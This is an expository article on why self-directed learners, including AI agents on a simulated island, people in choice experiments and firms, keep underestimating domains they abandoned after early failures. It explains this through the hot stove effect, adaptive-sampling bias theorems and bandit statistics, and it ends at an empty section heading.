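# Self-directed agents that retreat into domains where they already look competent

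## Agents that choose their own goals, and the argument that they avoid their weaknesses

A self-directed agent is a person, organisation or AI system that chooses which goals or tasks to attempt. A retired engineer deciding whether to learn Greek or the cello is self-directed, and so is a firm deciding which markets to enter. Much of the study of learning, in people and in machines, instead concerns cases where someone else sets the task, such as a pupil following a syllabus or a program being trained to win at chess.

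An agent that chooses its own goals learns from what it attempts, and it decides what to attempt partly based on what it has already learned about its abilities. If it picks goals by past success, it may stop attempting tasks it once failed at, and so keep both the weakness and a mistaken view of its abilities.

In a psychology experiment reported in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), 382 people chose among four families of cartoon monsters. Each choice brought up one monster, and the participant guessed which of two foods it liked and immediately learned whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, one visible feature determined the answer. The second family added an irrelevant feature, the third required combining two features, and in the fourth the answer was random, so there was nothing to learn. After 15 compulsory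 trials on each family, participants chose freely for 250 trials. The researchers asked 196 of them to learn as much as possible and told them there would be a test. They asked the other 186 only to finish.

People left to themselves spent 33% of their trials on the easiest family, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Those expecting a test spent about 21% there and 37% on the random family, where they succeeded least. The preference for the easiest family was slight and far from universal, since 52 of the 186 mastered all three learnable families without being asked.

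In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) give a more recent example, with artificial agents. They connected an ordinary AI coding assistant, running on Claude Opus 4.7, to a body on a simulated island with raised platforms, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and ran thirteen copies for thirty hours each. The opening message was "Begin", and a background file described the agent as curious and easily bored. The set-up gave no task or score. The conversation and the island reset every hour, but each agent kept its own files, where it had recorded events and techniques. The agents climbed, built towers, drew pictures with cubes and went bowling with the rock. In its first hour, one agent set out to reach the Spire, the island's highest point, and failed. An hour later it found that it could place the rock to gain height, reached the top and recorded the method in its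 notes.

Researchers who build agents that choose their own goals call them autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end". *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) surveys the field and applies the word to any architecture in which the agent selects its own goals. The researchers' model is the child, who spends years inventing and solving problems, and they aim to build a machine that acquires an open-ended set of skills in the same way. A looser form of the practice has since spread beyond the laboratory. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) describes people turning to AI systems to select goals as well as to complete them.

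### How the loop works

The survey by Colas and colleagues sets out the cycle as an algorithm. The agent observes its situation, picks a goal, acts towards it and stores what happened. It then scores the stored attempts and uses the scores to separately adjust how it pursues goals and how it picks them, before picking again.

The survey formally defines a goal as a compact description of the target paired with a function that measures progress towards it. A fully autotelic agent learns both, so it can score itself without an outside examiner.

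A language-model agent, an AI system in which a large language model chooses and carries out actions over many steps, can run the same cycle in plain words. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) describes a simple one built from a small model, Qwen3-4B. It proposes a task, solves it by writing and running code, saves a summary to a file, and consults that file before proposing the next task. When the agent didn't record a completed task, it tended to propose the same task again. It produced the most varied tasks when the instructions encouraged it to store the task, the action and the outcome together. The model's weights never change in this design or on the island, so whatever these agents learn about themselves, they learn through what they write down.

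An agent cannot keep a separate forecast for every goal it might think of, so it groups tasks into domains, such as "climbing" and "building". It treats the tasks in a domain as alike when it predicts how well it will do. A success estimate is the agent's current belief about its chance of succeeding in a domain. The simplest version is a running proportion, *s*/*n* for *s* successes in *n* attempts, though a language-model agent may have nothing more exact than a note that some technique is unreliable.

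A goal-selection rule uses success estimates and other signals, such as novelty or learning progress (the rate at which performance on a kind of goal is changing), to choose the next goal. A greedy rule uses only the success estimates and always selects the goal with the highest current estimate.

### Exploring and exploiting

A greedy rule is an extreme answer to a very general problem, which is how to balance exploration and exploitation. The organisation theorist James March gave the standard statement of this problem in a paper about firms, *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). He counts search, experimentation and play as exploration, and refinement, efficiency and execution as exploitation. Exploring an uncertain option yields information that may improve later choices, while exploiting uses existing information to do well now. The two compete because time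 or money spent on one is unavailable for the other.

March argues that a system that only explores puts resources into experiments but gets few of the benefits, because it has many undeveloped ideas and is good at none of them, while a system that only exploits can settle permanently on something second-rate. The pressures favour exploitation, because the returns from exploration are less certain, arrive later, and often go to a different part of the organisation from the one that did the exploring. For example, product development produces returns sooner and more visibly than basic research, so an organisation that learns from its own results will tend to learn that product development works.

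A greedy rule always exploits, so it leads the agent back to a neglected domain only if the others go so badly that the neglected one looks like the best remaining option. On the island, one agent made an attempt that a strictly greedy rule would have ruled out. Its notes stated as fact that it could not place the rock, so by its own estimate another attempt was not worth making. It tried anyway, at a greater height than before, and the placement worked.

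### The argument

Suppose an agent chooses its goals by past success, so it pursues goals with high estimated success rates and avoids those with low ones. This is supposed to have three consequences.

1. A low estimate in a neglected domain does not get corrected, because the agent no longer makes the attempts that could correct it.
2. Skill in that domain does not grow, because the agent gets no practice there.
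3. The agent judges itself by its track record, its success rate over the tasks it has attempted, and that record consists of tasks it chose.

The conclusion is that the agent ends up with a biased self-assessment and with lasting capability gaps, meaning real differences in skill between domains.

In a hypothetical example, an agent has succeeded in three of four attempts at building and failed both of its attempts at climbing, so it estimates its chances of success at 75% and zero. Under a greedy rule it will never climb again, because its three successes keep the building estimate above zero however many failures follow. The rule uses only these estimates, not the agent's true ability. If its true chance of success at climbing were 60%, it would still fail its first two attempts 16% of the time, and its estimate would then stay at zero.

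Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, describes the general asymmetry behind the first step. Learners that pursue what looks good and avoid what looks bad correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. The resulting tilt towards pessimism is called the hot stove effect. Bandura (1977), in *Self-efficacy*, describes a similar pattern in clinical psychology. Writing about fears and phobias, he argues that people avoid situations they believe to be beyond their skills. Those who persist in something that frightens them but is fairly safe have experiences that correct the belief, while those who give up early keep their low expectations for a long time. He also argues that repeated failures do the most damage when they come early.

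The classic source for the second step is again about firms. *The Myopia of Learning* (Levinthal and March, 1993) describes how organisations do more of what they are good at, become better at it through the extra experience, and so have a reason to do still more. Small initial differences between activities therefore widen. The paper is probably the nearest older statement of the whole argument, because it also covers the record that such a learner accumulates. As learners settle into the domains where they are competent, they see fewer and fewer failures, and if they generalise from that experience to other domains, they will overestimate their chances there.

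The third step is easiest to see in a laboratory game that Molinaro and colleagues adapted for language models from an earlier experiment with people. On each of 144 turns, the player picks one of six potions as the goal and guesses its recipe. The game ends with an unannounced test on every potion. A player who masters one recipe early and repeats it from then on has a nearly perfect record during the learning phase but fails the test. The record is accurate for each turn, but it contains almost no information about the other five potions.

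The building and climbing case shows that the bias can run in both directions. Suppose the agent attempts 100 more building tasks and succeeds at 75. Its track record is now 78 successes in 106 attempts, or about 74%. If its true chance of success at climbing is 60%, it would succeed about 68% of the time on an even mixture of the two kinds of task, assigned by somebody else. So the agent somewhat overestimates its overall ability and greatly underestimates its ability at climbing. The two errors can coexist because the two climbing failures make up less than 2% of the record.

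### A false belief and a missing skill

The conclusion covers both a false belief about skill, where the agent can do the task but thinks it can't, and a real lack of skill, where it can't do the task whatever it thinks. If the same agent had the same two failures but its true chance at climbing were 10% instead of 60%, its estimate would still be zero and it would behave the same way, so nothing in its own data would separate the two cases. But the low estimate would now be nearly right, and the agent would succeed only about 43% of the time on the even mixture of tasks.

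Bandura makes the same distinction for people, noting that expectation alone will not produce a performance if the person lacks the underlying capabilities. In a later paper, *Self-Efficacy Mechanism in Human Agency* (1982), he adds that people's judgements of their own efficacy, "whether accurate or faulty", influence which activities they take up.

Researchers can separate the two faults in the island agents because the agents' beliefs and techniques are stored in editable text files. After the thirty hours were over, Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of one piece of knowledge from an agent's memory and compared the edited copy with the original over repeated one-hour tasks. Agent 7 was among the weakest tower builders in the group. Its notes falsely claimed that the command for placing blocks could not stack them reliably and that throwing them was better. Erasing this claim was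 enough for the agent to build significantly taller towers, which shows that it already had the ability.

Agent 12 is the other case. The other twelve agents all recorded a way of combining a jump with a forward movement that gets the body onto a raised platform. Agent 12 never did, and it never stood on a platform, either in its thirty hours or in the tests afterwards. It spent most of its time drawing on the ground with cubes, a new figure in each of twenty-five consecutive sessions, among them an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat. Cloos and colleagues discuss it alongside Agent 7 as an example of false belief, but what they report is an omission: its notes lacked the technique, and the agent would have had to discover it or get it from somewhere else. (That Agent 12 drew instead of climbing does not show that failure had put it off climbing. It may simply never have hit on the trick.)

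The researchers could also remove a skill on purpose. Agent 2 had learned that throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes, which let it build more than the two five-block towers possible with the original twelve. When the researchers erased that knowledge, its average fell from six towers to two, but its scores on the three other tasks did not change.

The two faults need different remedies. One or a few honest attempts may be enough to expose a false belief, but building a missing skill takes practice, and the first attempts will probably go badly and seem to confirm the low estimate. The false belief can also lead to the missing skill, because an agent that wrongly thinks it is bad at something, and so never practises, may eventually fall so far behind that the belief becomes true.

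The agent in this argument only has to repeat what has worked to end up avoiding its weaknesses, and it need not want to hide them. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, make a closely related point about people and institutions that seem averse to risk or resistant to change. Observers usually attribute such behavior to temperament or culture, but Denrell and March show how it can arise from the habit of repeating successful actions. If asked about its abilities, the builder with the two failed climbs would say it was good overall and hopeless at climbing, which would be a faithful report of its evidence.

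## The hot stove effect: why underestimates last longer than overestimates

If the agent's two failed climbs had been successes, it would have overestimated its climbing (100%, against a true 60%), but it would have kept climbing and soon discovered the error. This tendency of underestimates to outlast overestimates is called the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark, retold by Fujikawa (2009) in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on any stove again, even a cold one.

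In *The Hot Stove Effect*, Denrell and Le Mens (2023) use restaurants as an everyday example. People go back to restaurants they liked, so a diner whose first meal at a mediocre restaurant was unusually good returns and is disappointed. If the first meal at a good restaurant was unusually bad, the diner stays away and never learns that the restaurant is good.

### Two domains of equal difficulty

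Suppose an agent has two domains, and its true chance of success is 60% in both. It tries each domain once. After that, it always chooses the domain with the higher average success so far, and chooses at random when the averages are equal. The first two attempts can both succeed, both fail, or end in one success and one failure.

- One succeeds and the other fails (48% of runs). The estimates are now 100% and zero, so the agent returns to the domain where it succeeded. Its average there drifts down towards 60% but can never reach zero, because the record contains a success. The agent never tries the other domain again.
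- Both fail (16%). The agent picks at random between two estimates of zero until something works. From then on the domain with the success stays above zero, and the agent never returns to the other.
- Both succeed (36%). Each record contains a success, so neither estimate can ever fall to zero.

So in 64% of runs, the agent's estimate for one of two equally easy domains stays at zero permanently, even though its arithmetic is correct.

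In this set-up, an abandoned domain can keep an estimate that is too low but not one that is too high. Suppose the agent has left a domain with an estimate of 80%. Its average in the domain it is using will settle towards 60%, and as soon as that average drops below 80%, the greedy rule sends the agent back. Even the lucky 36% of runs can end in a lasting underestimate, since the agent may leave one domain after one success and one failure while its average in the other stays around 60% and never again falls to 50%.

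Each domain's estimate has a 32% chance of ending at zero and no chance of ending above 60%, so over many runs the final estimate averages at most 41%.

A longer trial period helps. If the agent makes two attempts at each domain before turning greedy, the chance that it writes one off at zero falls from 64% to 29%, and with five attempts at each it falls to 2%. More domains make write-offs more likely. An agent that tries each of ten domains once, with a 60% success rate in each, will write off about four on average and has only a 0.6% chance of writing off none.

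### Risky and unfamiliar options

Denrell and March described the effect for payoffs of any kind, and argued that it biases learners against risky options and new ones. If an option always pays the same, one try reveals its value. An option with the same average payoff but variable results will sometimes start badly, and a learner who then leaves it cannot find out that the start was bad luck.

Two later papers by Denrell turn this into formal models. *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005) applies it to impressions of other people. We usually see more of the people we like, so a bad first impression reduces the contact that might have changed it. When contact happens anyway, the impression has more chances to improve, as with a colleague at the next desk rather than someone in another building. Denrell offers this as an explanation of why people rate those near them more favourably and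 judge members of other groups more harshly, without assuming that anyone processes information in a prejudiced way.

*Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (Denrell, 2007) models a learner who chooses between a sure payoff and a gamble. Denrell shows that a learner who cares only about the average payoff may come to prefer the sure payoff even when the gamble has the same average and is symmetrical, so that good and bad surprises are equally likely and equally large. If the gamble is negatively skewed, meaning that it usually pays a little more than its average and occasionally a lot less, learners can end up seeking risk, because the first few tries usually make the gamble look better than it is.

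Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, give Denrell's condition for a case where the gamble is better than the sure option. The sure option pays 1, and the gamble pays 1.5 on average with a standard deviation of 1. The learner's belief moves a fraction *α*, the learning rate, of the way towards each new payoff. A second parameter, *β*, measures how closely choices follow beliefs. The learner chooses at random when *β* is zero and approaches a greedy rule as *β* grows. In the long run, the learner takes the sure option more often than not whenever *α*(*β* + 1) is greater than 2. The threshold is *β* = 3 for a learner who moves halfway towards each new payoff, and *β* = 19 for one who moves a tenth of the way.

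So a learner goes wrong by reacting strongly to the latest result and then acting firmly on that reaction. Denrell and March had similarly concluded that a learner who adapts more slowly or less precisely, or remembers less reliably, is more willing to try risky and new activities. But they add that the same slowness keeps the learner longer with options that really are bad.

Toyokawa and Gaissmaier also model the effect as a large group of people moving between a sure option and a gamble. Each person either likes or dislikes the gamble, and only those taking it can change their minds about it. People mostly move to the option they prefer and occasionally to the other one. Those who dislike the gamble and take the sure option are then at a "dead end", since they rarely leave and learn nothing while they stay. Suppose people move towards their preferred option at a rate of 0.7 and towards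 the other at 0.2, and 70% of those who gamble have a good experience. By the model's equation, the group settles with five people on the sure option for every four on the gamble. At these rates, the gamble attracts a majority only if more than 78% of experiences with it are good.

### When a bad start only shrinks the sample

Few learners avoid an option completely. A firm that prefers graduates of one university may still hire a few from another when it can't fill its positions. Denrell uses this example in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* to introduce a more general model, in which a learner samples an option less after a bad start, rather than not at all.

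The learner samples one option in two periods. Each payoff comes from a normal distribution whose true mean is zero and whose standard deviation is *σ*. In the first period the learner takes *k* draws and averages them. If that average is above a threshold *c*, the learner takes *h* more draws (*h* for high), and otherwise takes *l* more (*l* for low). The final belief is the plain average of all the draws from both periods. Its expected value is

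−σ√k(h − l) / (√(2π)(k + l)(k + h)) × exp(−c²k / 2σ²)

where exp is the exponential function. Since the true mean is zero, this expected value is also the bias.

For example, a learner might start with two draws, then take ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. If the draws have a standard deviation of 1, then *k* = 2, *h* = 10, *l* = 1, *σ* = 1 and *c* = 0, and the exponential factor is 1. The numerator is √2 × 9, or about 12.7, and the denominator is √(2π) × 3 × 12, or about 90.2, which gives a bias of −0.141. Denrell reports that 58.7% of the learners' averages come out too low in simulation, very close to the exact value of 58.5%.

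The bias arises because the first sample counts for less when the second sample is larger. Suppose the first two draws average +1, so that they sum to 2. The learner takes ten more, which should sum to about zero, so the expected final average is 2/12, or one sixth. If the first two draws average −1, the learner takes only one more, and the expected final average is −2/3. The two starts are equally likely, but the bad one moves the expected final average four times as far from zero. Over all possible starts, the good ones contribute +0.047 to the expected final average and the bad ones −0.188, for a total of −0.141. Learners are also less likely to reverse a bad first impression. A negative first average turns positive by the end only 20% of the time, while a positive one turns negative 37% of the time.

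In the formula, the sign of the bias depends on *h* − *l*, so a learner who investigates bad starts more thoroughly than good ones would be biased upwards. With the threshold at the true mean, the size of the bias is proportional to *σ*, and when Denrell raises *σ* from 1 to 5, the bias grows from −0.141 to −0.705. The exponential factor shrinks as the threshold moves away from the true mean in either direction, because nearly all learners then fall on the same side of it and take the same number of draws. With the threshold at 1 instead of zero, the bias in the example shrinks to about −0.05.

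Denrell then proves that little of this depends on the details.

Theorem 1 covers payoffs with any distribution, including simple success or failure, and assumes that the second sample always contains at least one draw. The expected final average is below the true mean if the second sample gets larger as the first average gets higher, and above it if the second sample gets smaller. This is because the bias equals the covariance between the first average and its weight in the final average. When higher first averages lead to larger second samples, they carry less weight, so the covariance is negative.

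Theorem 2 concerns how many learners are wrong, not how wrong they are on average. If the payoff distribution is symmetrical with a single peak, more than half of the learners end up with estimates below the true mean. A sum of many draws is more likely to be large, in either direction, than a sum of a few, so a big second sample overturns a first impression more often than a small one does. The theorem does not apply directly to success and failure with a 60% chance of success, because that distribution is not symmetrical.

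Theorem 3 covers a learner who, instead of taking a plain average, moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each new payoff, so recent payoffs count more. The result is the same as in Theorem 1, provided the starting belief is unbiased. If the learner moves halfway each time, the first impression keeps half its original weight after one more payoff and about a thousandth after ten. Theorem 3 doesn't settle whether a Bayesian learner, who allows for sample size, does any better.

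### Why avoidance makes the bias permanent

The bias in Denrell's model fades if the learner keeps sampling after bad starts as well as good ones, because the average of a growing sample converges on the true mean. The table applies the formula to a learner who begins with two draws, with *σ* = 1 and *c* = 0. The formula also holds for full avoidance, where *l* = 0.

| Further draws after a good start | Further draws after a bad start | Bias |
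|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | −0.141 |
| 100 | 10 | −0.041 |
| 1,000 | 100 | −0.005 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.235 |
| 100 | 0 | −0.277 |
| 1,000 | 0 | −0.282 |

In the first three rows, the learner takes ten times as many draws after a good start as after a bad one, but the bias still almost disappears because a hundred further draws are enough to outweigh two unlucky ones. In the last three rows, the bias gets slightly worse with more data because the extra draws all go to learners who started well, which removes the overestimates and leaves the underestimates unchanged.

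The greedy agent with two domains belongs with the last three rows. After a first failure in one domain and a success in the other, it never tries the failed domain again, so its estimate for that domain stays the same however often it succeeds elsewhere. An agent that occasionally returned to the failed domain would belong with the first three rows and would eventually get the estimate right, though this might take a long time if it rarely returned.

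### The same bias in the statistics of bandit problems

Statisticians have found this bias in multi-armed bandit problems, which are named after slot machines. In these problems, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs and sees only the payoff of the one chosen. Companies use bandit methods to test versions of a web page, and medical researchers use similar ones to assign more patients in a trial to the more promising treatments. An analyst who later wants to know how good each option was will naturally look at its average result.

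Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that when past results guide which option is chosen next, the averages of those results tend to be too low for every option, including the best one. Their theorem requires the choice rule to meet two conditions. The first, which they call Exploit, is that if the rule chooses an option when its average is low, it would also choose that option in the same circumstances if its average were higher. The second is that when the rule passes over an option, that option's results don't affect which other option it chooses. A greedy rule and several more sophisticated ones meet both conditions.

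Their smallest example closely resembles the two-domain agent after its third attempt. A greedy agent tries two options once each, then takes whichever did better, choosing the first if they tie. If the true success rates are *μ*₁ and *μ*₂, the bias is −½*μ*₁(1 − *μ*₁)*μ*₂ for the first option and −½*μ*₂(1 − *μ*₂)(1 − *μ*₁) for the second. With both rates at 0.6, the biases are −0.072 and −0.048, or −0.06 each if the agent breaks ties at random. So a single greedy choice lowers the average estimate from 60% to 54%, and it eventually falls to 41% or less.

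The factor *μ*(1 − *μ*) in these expressions is the variance of a success-or-failure result, and it plays the same role as *σ* in Denrell's formula. It is largest when *μ* is 50%, so if nothing else about the choice changes, an agent is most exposed to the bias in moderately difficult domains, where a single result is the least reliable estimate of the true success rate.

Nie and colleagues also simulated longer runs. With two normally distributed options whose true means were 1 and 0.75, the greedy rule produced a bias of −0.29 after eight draws and still −0.2 after a thousand. Choosing at random a tenth of the time reduced the bias to essentially zero in long runs. With five options and a hundred draws, the greedy rule produced underestimates for at least three of the five in 66% of runs.

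This is compatible with the winner's curse, in which the option that comes out on top in a comparison tends to be overrated. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, separate the two effects. They call the title of the earlier paper "unfortunately misleading for practitioners", because its theorem applies only when both the option and the time are fixed in advance. Sampling an option more when it looks good pushes its average down, while stopping when results look good and choosing which option to report because it looks good both push the average up.

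The effect of stopping can be large. Suppose an agent practises a task with a true success rate of 60% until its first success, then stops and records its success rate. The recorded rate will average about 77%, according to a formula from Shin and colleagues. Choosing which result to report also biases the estimate upward. If the agent tries two domains once each, both with a true rate of 60%, the higher of the two estimates averages 84%, because it is 100% unless both attempts fail. Shin and colleagues prove that for lil'UCB, a well-known bandit algorithm that decides when to stop and then reports the option it sampled most, the upward biases always outweigh any downward bias, so the reported average is too high.

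The bias that sampling and stopping introduce into any named option's average equals minus the covariance between that average and the number of times the learner sampled the option, divided by the expected value of that number. The bias is negative when higher averages go with more samples. Someone who asks about the agent's climbing in particular should therefore expect an underestimate, but someone who asks about whatever the agent currently rates highest may well get an overestimate.

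### How much of people's behaviour it explains

We can derive mathematically how an agent will behave if it always picks the option with the best average payoff so far. People don't follow that rule, and psychologists disagree about how much of human caution comes from the hot stove effect.

In the usual experiment, people choose between two unmarked buttons many times and learn what each one pays only by pressing it. Researchers can remove the hot stove effect by also showing what the other button would have paid, because people then keep seeing the results of an option they avoid. Denrell's 2007 model predicts that this extra information makes people take more risks.

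Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez (2022), in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, ran such an experiment with 525 people, who each made 100 choices between two buttons. One always paid 250 points and the other paid either 500 or nothing. For some participants the chance of 500 stayed at 50%, so the two buttons were worth the same on average. Among these participants, those who saw only the result of the button they chose took the gamble 38% of the time, compared with 44% for those who saw both results, a difference in the predicted direction. But the hot stove effect cannot explain why the second group still preferred the sure button, since they saw every result of the gamble whether they took it or not.

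In two other versions, the chance of 500 either rose steadily from almost zero to certainty over the 100 choices or fell steadily the other way. People were slower to notice the improvement than the decline. In the second half, those who saw only their own results chose the better button 67% of the time when the gamble was getting worse and 44% when it was getting better. Those who saw both results did so 64% and 52% of the time. Seeing both results roughly halved the gap, from 23 percentage points to 12, and Konstantinidis and colleagues conclude that the hot stove effect is not the only cause of the slow adaptation. Some people seem to stick with an early judgement even when they can see the evidence against it.

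A second dispute concerns rare events. Erev and Barron proposed that people rely on small samples of their past experience. These samples usually contain no rare events, so people act as if such events were rarer than they are. When the rare event is bad, this makes a gamble look better than it is, while the hot stove effect makes it look worse, so the two explanations predict opposite choices.

Fujikawa gave 42 students in Kyoto three problems from Barron and Erev's experiments. Each student made 400 choices on each problem and saw only the payoff of the button they pressed. The last two columns show how often people chose the option with the higher average payoff.

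| Problem | Option with the higher average | Other option | Barron and Erev (48 people each) | Kyoto (42 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 points with 80% chance | 3 points for certain | 63% | 48% |
| 2 | 4 points with 20% chance | 3 points with 25% chance | 51% | 55% |
| 3 | 32 points with 10% chance | 3 points for certain | 28% | 22% |

Problem 1 can distinguish the two explanations because its rare event is the 20% chance of getting nothing. Reliance on small samples should therefore draw people towards the gamble, while the hot stove effect should drive them away. Barron and Erev's 63% suggested that reliance on small samples was the stronger force. Fujikawa takes the 48% in Kyoto as a sign that the two are about equally strong. Problem 3 can't distinguish them because both predict too few gambles. Its rare event is a large win, which someone relying on small samples will usually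 miss, and someone who gets nothing a few times may give up before it comes.

The 48% is an average over very different people. Of the 42 students, 24 chose the better button more than half the time, while eight chose it in fewer than 5% of their 400 presses. The hot stove effect would produce roughly this kind of split, with some people stuck after a bad start and the rest still learning. But two of the eight never pressed the better button at all, so a bad experience with it can't explain why they avoided it. Three others pressed it exactly once. With a spread this wide and fewer than fifty people in each study, the gap between 63% and 48% is weak evidence about which force is stronger.

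Fujikawa's point about method probably matters more than the new percentages. Most of the clearest demonstrations that people neglect rare events come from experiments that show the payoffs of both options or have people sample freely before choosing. These designs remove the hot stove effect, so they can't show how strong it is when people see only the results of what they chose. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, a review of this research, reports that neglect of rare events is the robust pattern overall, but that the hot stove effect can produce the opposite. Whether it does depends on the feedback, on what people believe caused the bad result, and on whether they can take precautions, since someone who can check whether the stove is on has less reason to avoid it.

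Toyokawa and Gaissmaier tested the idea of a dead end with 585 people, of whom 185 worked alone and 400 in groups of two to eight. Group members could see what the others chose but not what they earned. Seeing others choose a gamble could still draw them back to it after they had abandoned it. In the models that best fitted the data, others' choices carried about a tenth of the weight in each group member's decisions. Simulations with those models predicted more risk-taking in groups than alone, most clearly in the tasks where the gamble was the better option. This supports the mechanism, though less directly than comparing the raw choices would.

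The clearest contrary result comes from Biele, Erev and Ert, in *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, where the chances of winning changed over time. In two experiments, the typical participant did not learn to avoid risk. People were more likely to repeat a risky choice after a win than after a loss, as the hot stove effect requires, but they also tended to stay with a risky choice even after it had lost. Unlike a strictly greedy rule, this inertia gives an option a second and third try after a bad start.

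## Whether a rational learner escapes, and when avoiding a weak domain is right

The learners who show the hot stove effect take plain averages and never try anything just to find out about it. An obvious objection is that a better reasoner would not make these mistakes.

Better reasoning does improve the estimates. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior belief about what domains are like and revises it by the rules of probability. Suppose the builder with two failed climbs starts by treating every success rate from zero to 100% as equally likely. Its record then gives estimates of 25% for climbing and 67% for building. These are more sensible than the plain averages of zero and 75%, but a greedy rule still picks building. If the agent's true success rate at building is 75%, its estimate will settle near that figure, and it will almost certainly never climb again.

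### Right on average, too low for most

Denrell proves two theorems about Bayesian learners who take larger samples after good news. Each learner faces an option of unknown value but knows the distribution that value was drawn from.

By Theorem 4, the average final belief across all learners equals the mean of the prior, for any distribution and any rule for choosing the second sample. This is because a Bayesian learner cannot expect its estimate to rise or fall on average. If it expected the next results to lower its estimate, it would already have lowered it.

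Most learners nevertheless end up below the prior mean if the payoffs and the prior are normally distributed and higher first beliefs lead to larger second samples (Theorem 5).

A small example shows how both can hold. Suppose an agent's true chance of success is 80% in half of all domains and 20% in the other half. The agent knows this, so it estimates a 50% chance of success in an unfamiliar domain. It tries once, leaves if it fails, and tries twice more if it succeeds.

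| Results | Share of agents | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, then left | 50% | 32% |
| Success, then two failures | 8% | 32% |
| Success, then one success and one failure | 16% | 68% |
| Three successes | 26% | 79% |

The average final estimate is exactly 50%, but 58% of the agents are below it. The average stays at 50% because the low estimates are 18 percentage points below the prior mean, while the high ones are 18 or 29 points above it. Denrell explains the normal case the same way. The pessimists have smaller samples, so they are less confident and their estimates stay closer to the prior mean.

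None of these agents is reasoning badly. One in five of those with an estimate of 32% is in an 80% domain, and their estimate already includes that possibility. But an agent in an 80% domain ends up with the low estimate 23% of the time, while an agent in a 20% domain ends up with a high one only 7% of the time.

Denrell also simulated learners who see two payoffs, then ten more if their belief is positive or one more if it is negative. With a prior mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 for both the prior and the payoffs, 53.4% ended up with a negative belief, compared with 50% for any fixed sample size. Noisier payoffs make the imbalance worse. (Denrell reports 57.7% for payoffs with a variance of 5. An exact calculation gives 55.9% for that case, and 57.7% for a standard deviation of 5.)

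Theorem 4 is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it averages over good and bad options. In another of Denrell's examples, the prior mean is zero, the true value is 5, and the learner sees one payoff whose noise is as large as the spread of the prior. The learner's expected belief is then 2.5. So an agent that is unusually good at something will tend to underrate itself until it has plenty of evidence, and an agent that leaves early never gets that evidence.

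*Rational Learning and Information Sampling* (2011) proves that people can make systematic errors even when they process their information perfectly and know how their sample came about, if their search is "interested", meaning they care about the payoffs they get while learning.

### Giving up correctly and being wrong

A rational agent that plans ahead will sometimes explore a domain that looks worse, but this doesn't guarantee that it will end up in the better one. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) analyzes a seller who doesn't know how well each of several prices will sell. If the seller values later profits less than earlier ones, it can experiment optimally and still, with positive probability, settle on a worse price forever.

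The island tasks can illustrate why. Suppose an agent knows that it succeeds at building 60% of the time, and thinks its chance of succeeding at climbing is equally likely to be 80% or 20%. Each success is worth 90% as much as one that comes an attempt earlier (a discount factor of 0.9). Climbing looks worse at first, with an average chance of 50%, but the optimal plan is to start with climbing and return to building permanently as soon as failures outnumber successes. The agent is certain to reach that point if its chance at climbing is 20%, and will still reach it 25% of the time if its chance is 80%.

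When failures first outnumber successes, the chance that climbing is the better domain has fallen to 20%. The next climb has only a 32% chance of success, and the possible later gains are too small to make up for the likely losses. So the agent is right to stop, although it knows it may be leaving the better domain. After that it only builds, which gives it no evidence about climbing, so its belief never changes.

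Judged in advance, this is the best plan available, because it raises the agent's discounted average success rate from 60% to about 65%. But in one run out of eight, the agent gets stuck in the worse domain permanently. This happens less often to a more patient agent.

| Discount factor | When the optimal learner gives up climbing | Chance of giving up for ever if the true rate is 80% |
|---|---|---|
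| 0.6 | It never starts | 100% |
| 0.9 | One more failure than successes | 25% |
| 0.95 | Two more failures than successes | 6.3% |
| 0.99 | Three more failures than successes | 1.6% |

Fudenberg and He (2026), in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, prove that this pattern holds for a broad class of priors. The loss from not knowing the truth shrinks to zero as the learner becomes more patient, even in the worst case. But they also give a prior that puts a lump of probability on a single value, under which every optimal learner stays with the worse option for ever at some true value. Rothschild's result also depends on discounting. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) cites a 1981 proof by Kelly that an undiscounted version of the Gittins index rule, a standard optimal rule, leads to complete learning.

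The result is starker when the learner chooses from a continuous range. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) gives the example of a firm deciding how far to shift its advertising. Sales are a fixed amount plus a slope times the size of the shift, plus noise, and a shift of *x* costs *x*²/2. Suppose the fixed amount and the slope are both 10, so that the best shift is 10. A firm that believes the fixed amount is 26 and the slope is 8 will choose a shift of 8 and expect average sales of 90. Its sales do average 90, so nothing in its results looks wrong, but its profit averages 58 instead of 60.

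To discover the error, the firm would have to keep varying its advertising. But once it is fairly sure of its belief, the information it would gain isn't valuable enough to justify more experiments. Kaji and colleagues prove that, for every discount factor below one, a firm that starts close to such a belief and is confident enough of it will very probably stay there. Under their conditions, a rational decision maker picks a strategy that it knows will not reveal the truth. They note that outside data, compulsory experiments or competitors' actions could change this.

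### What an agent loses by declining tasks

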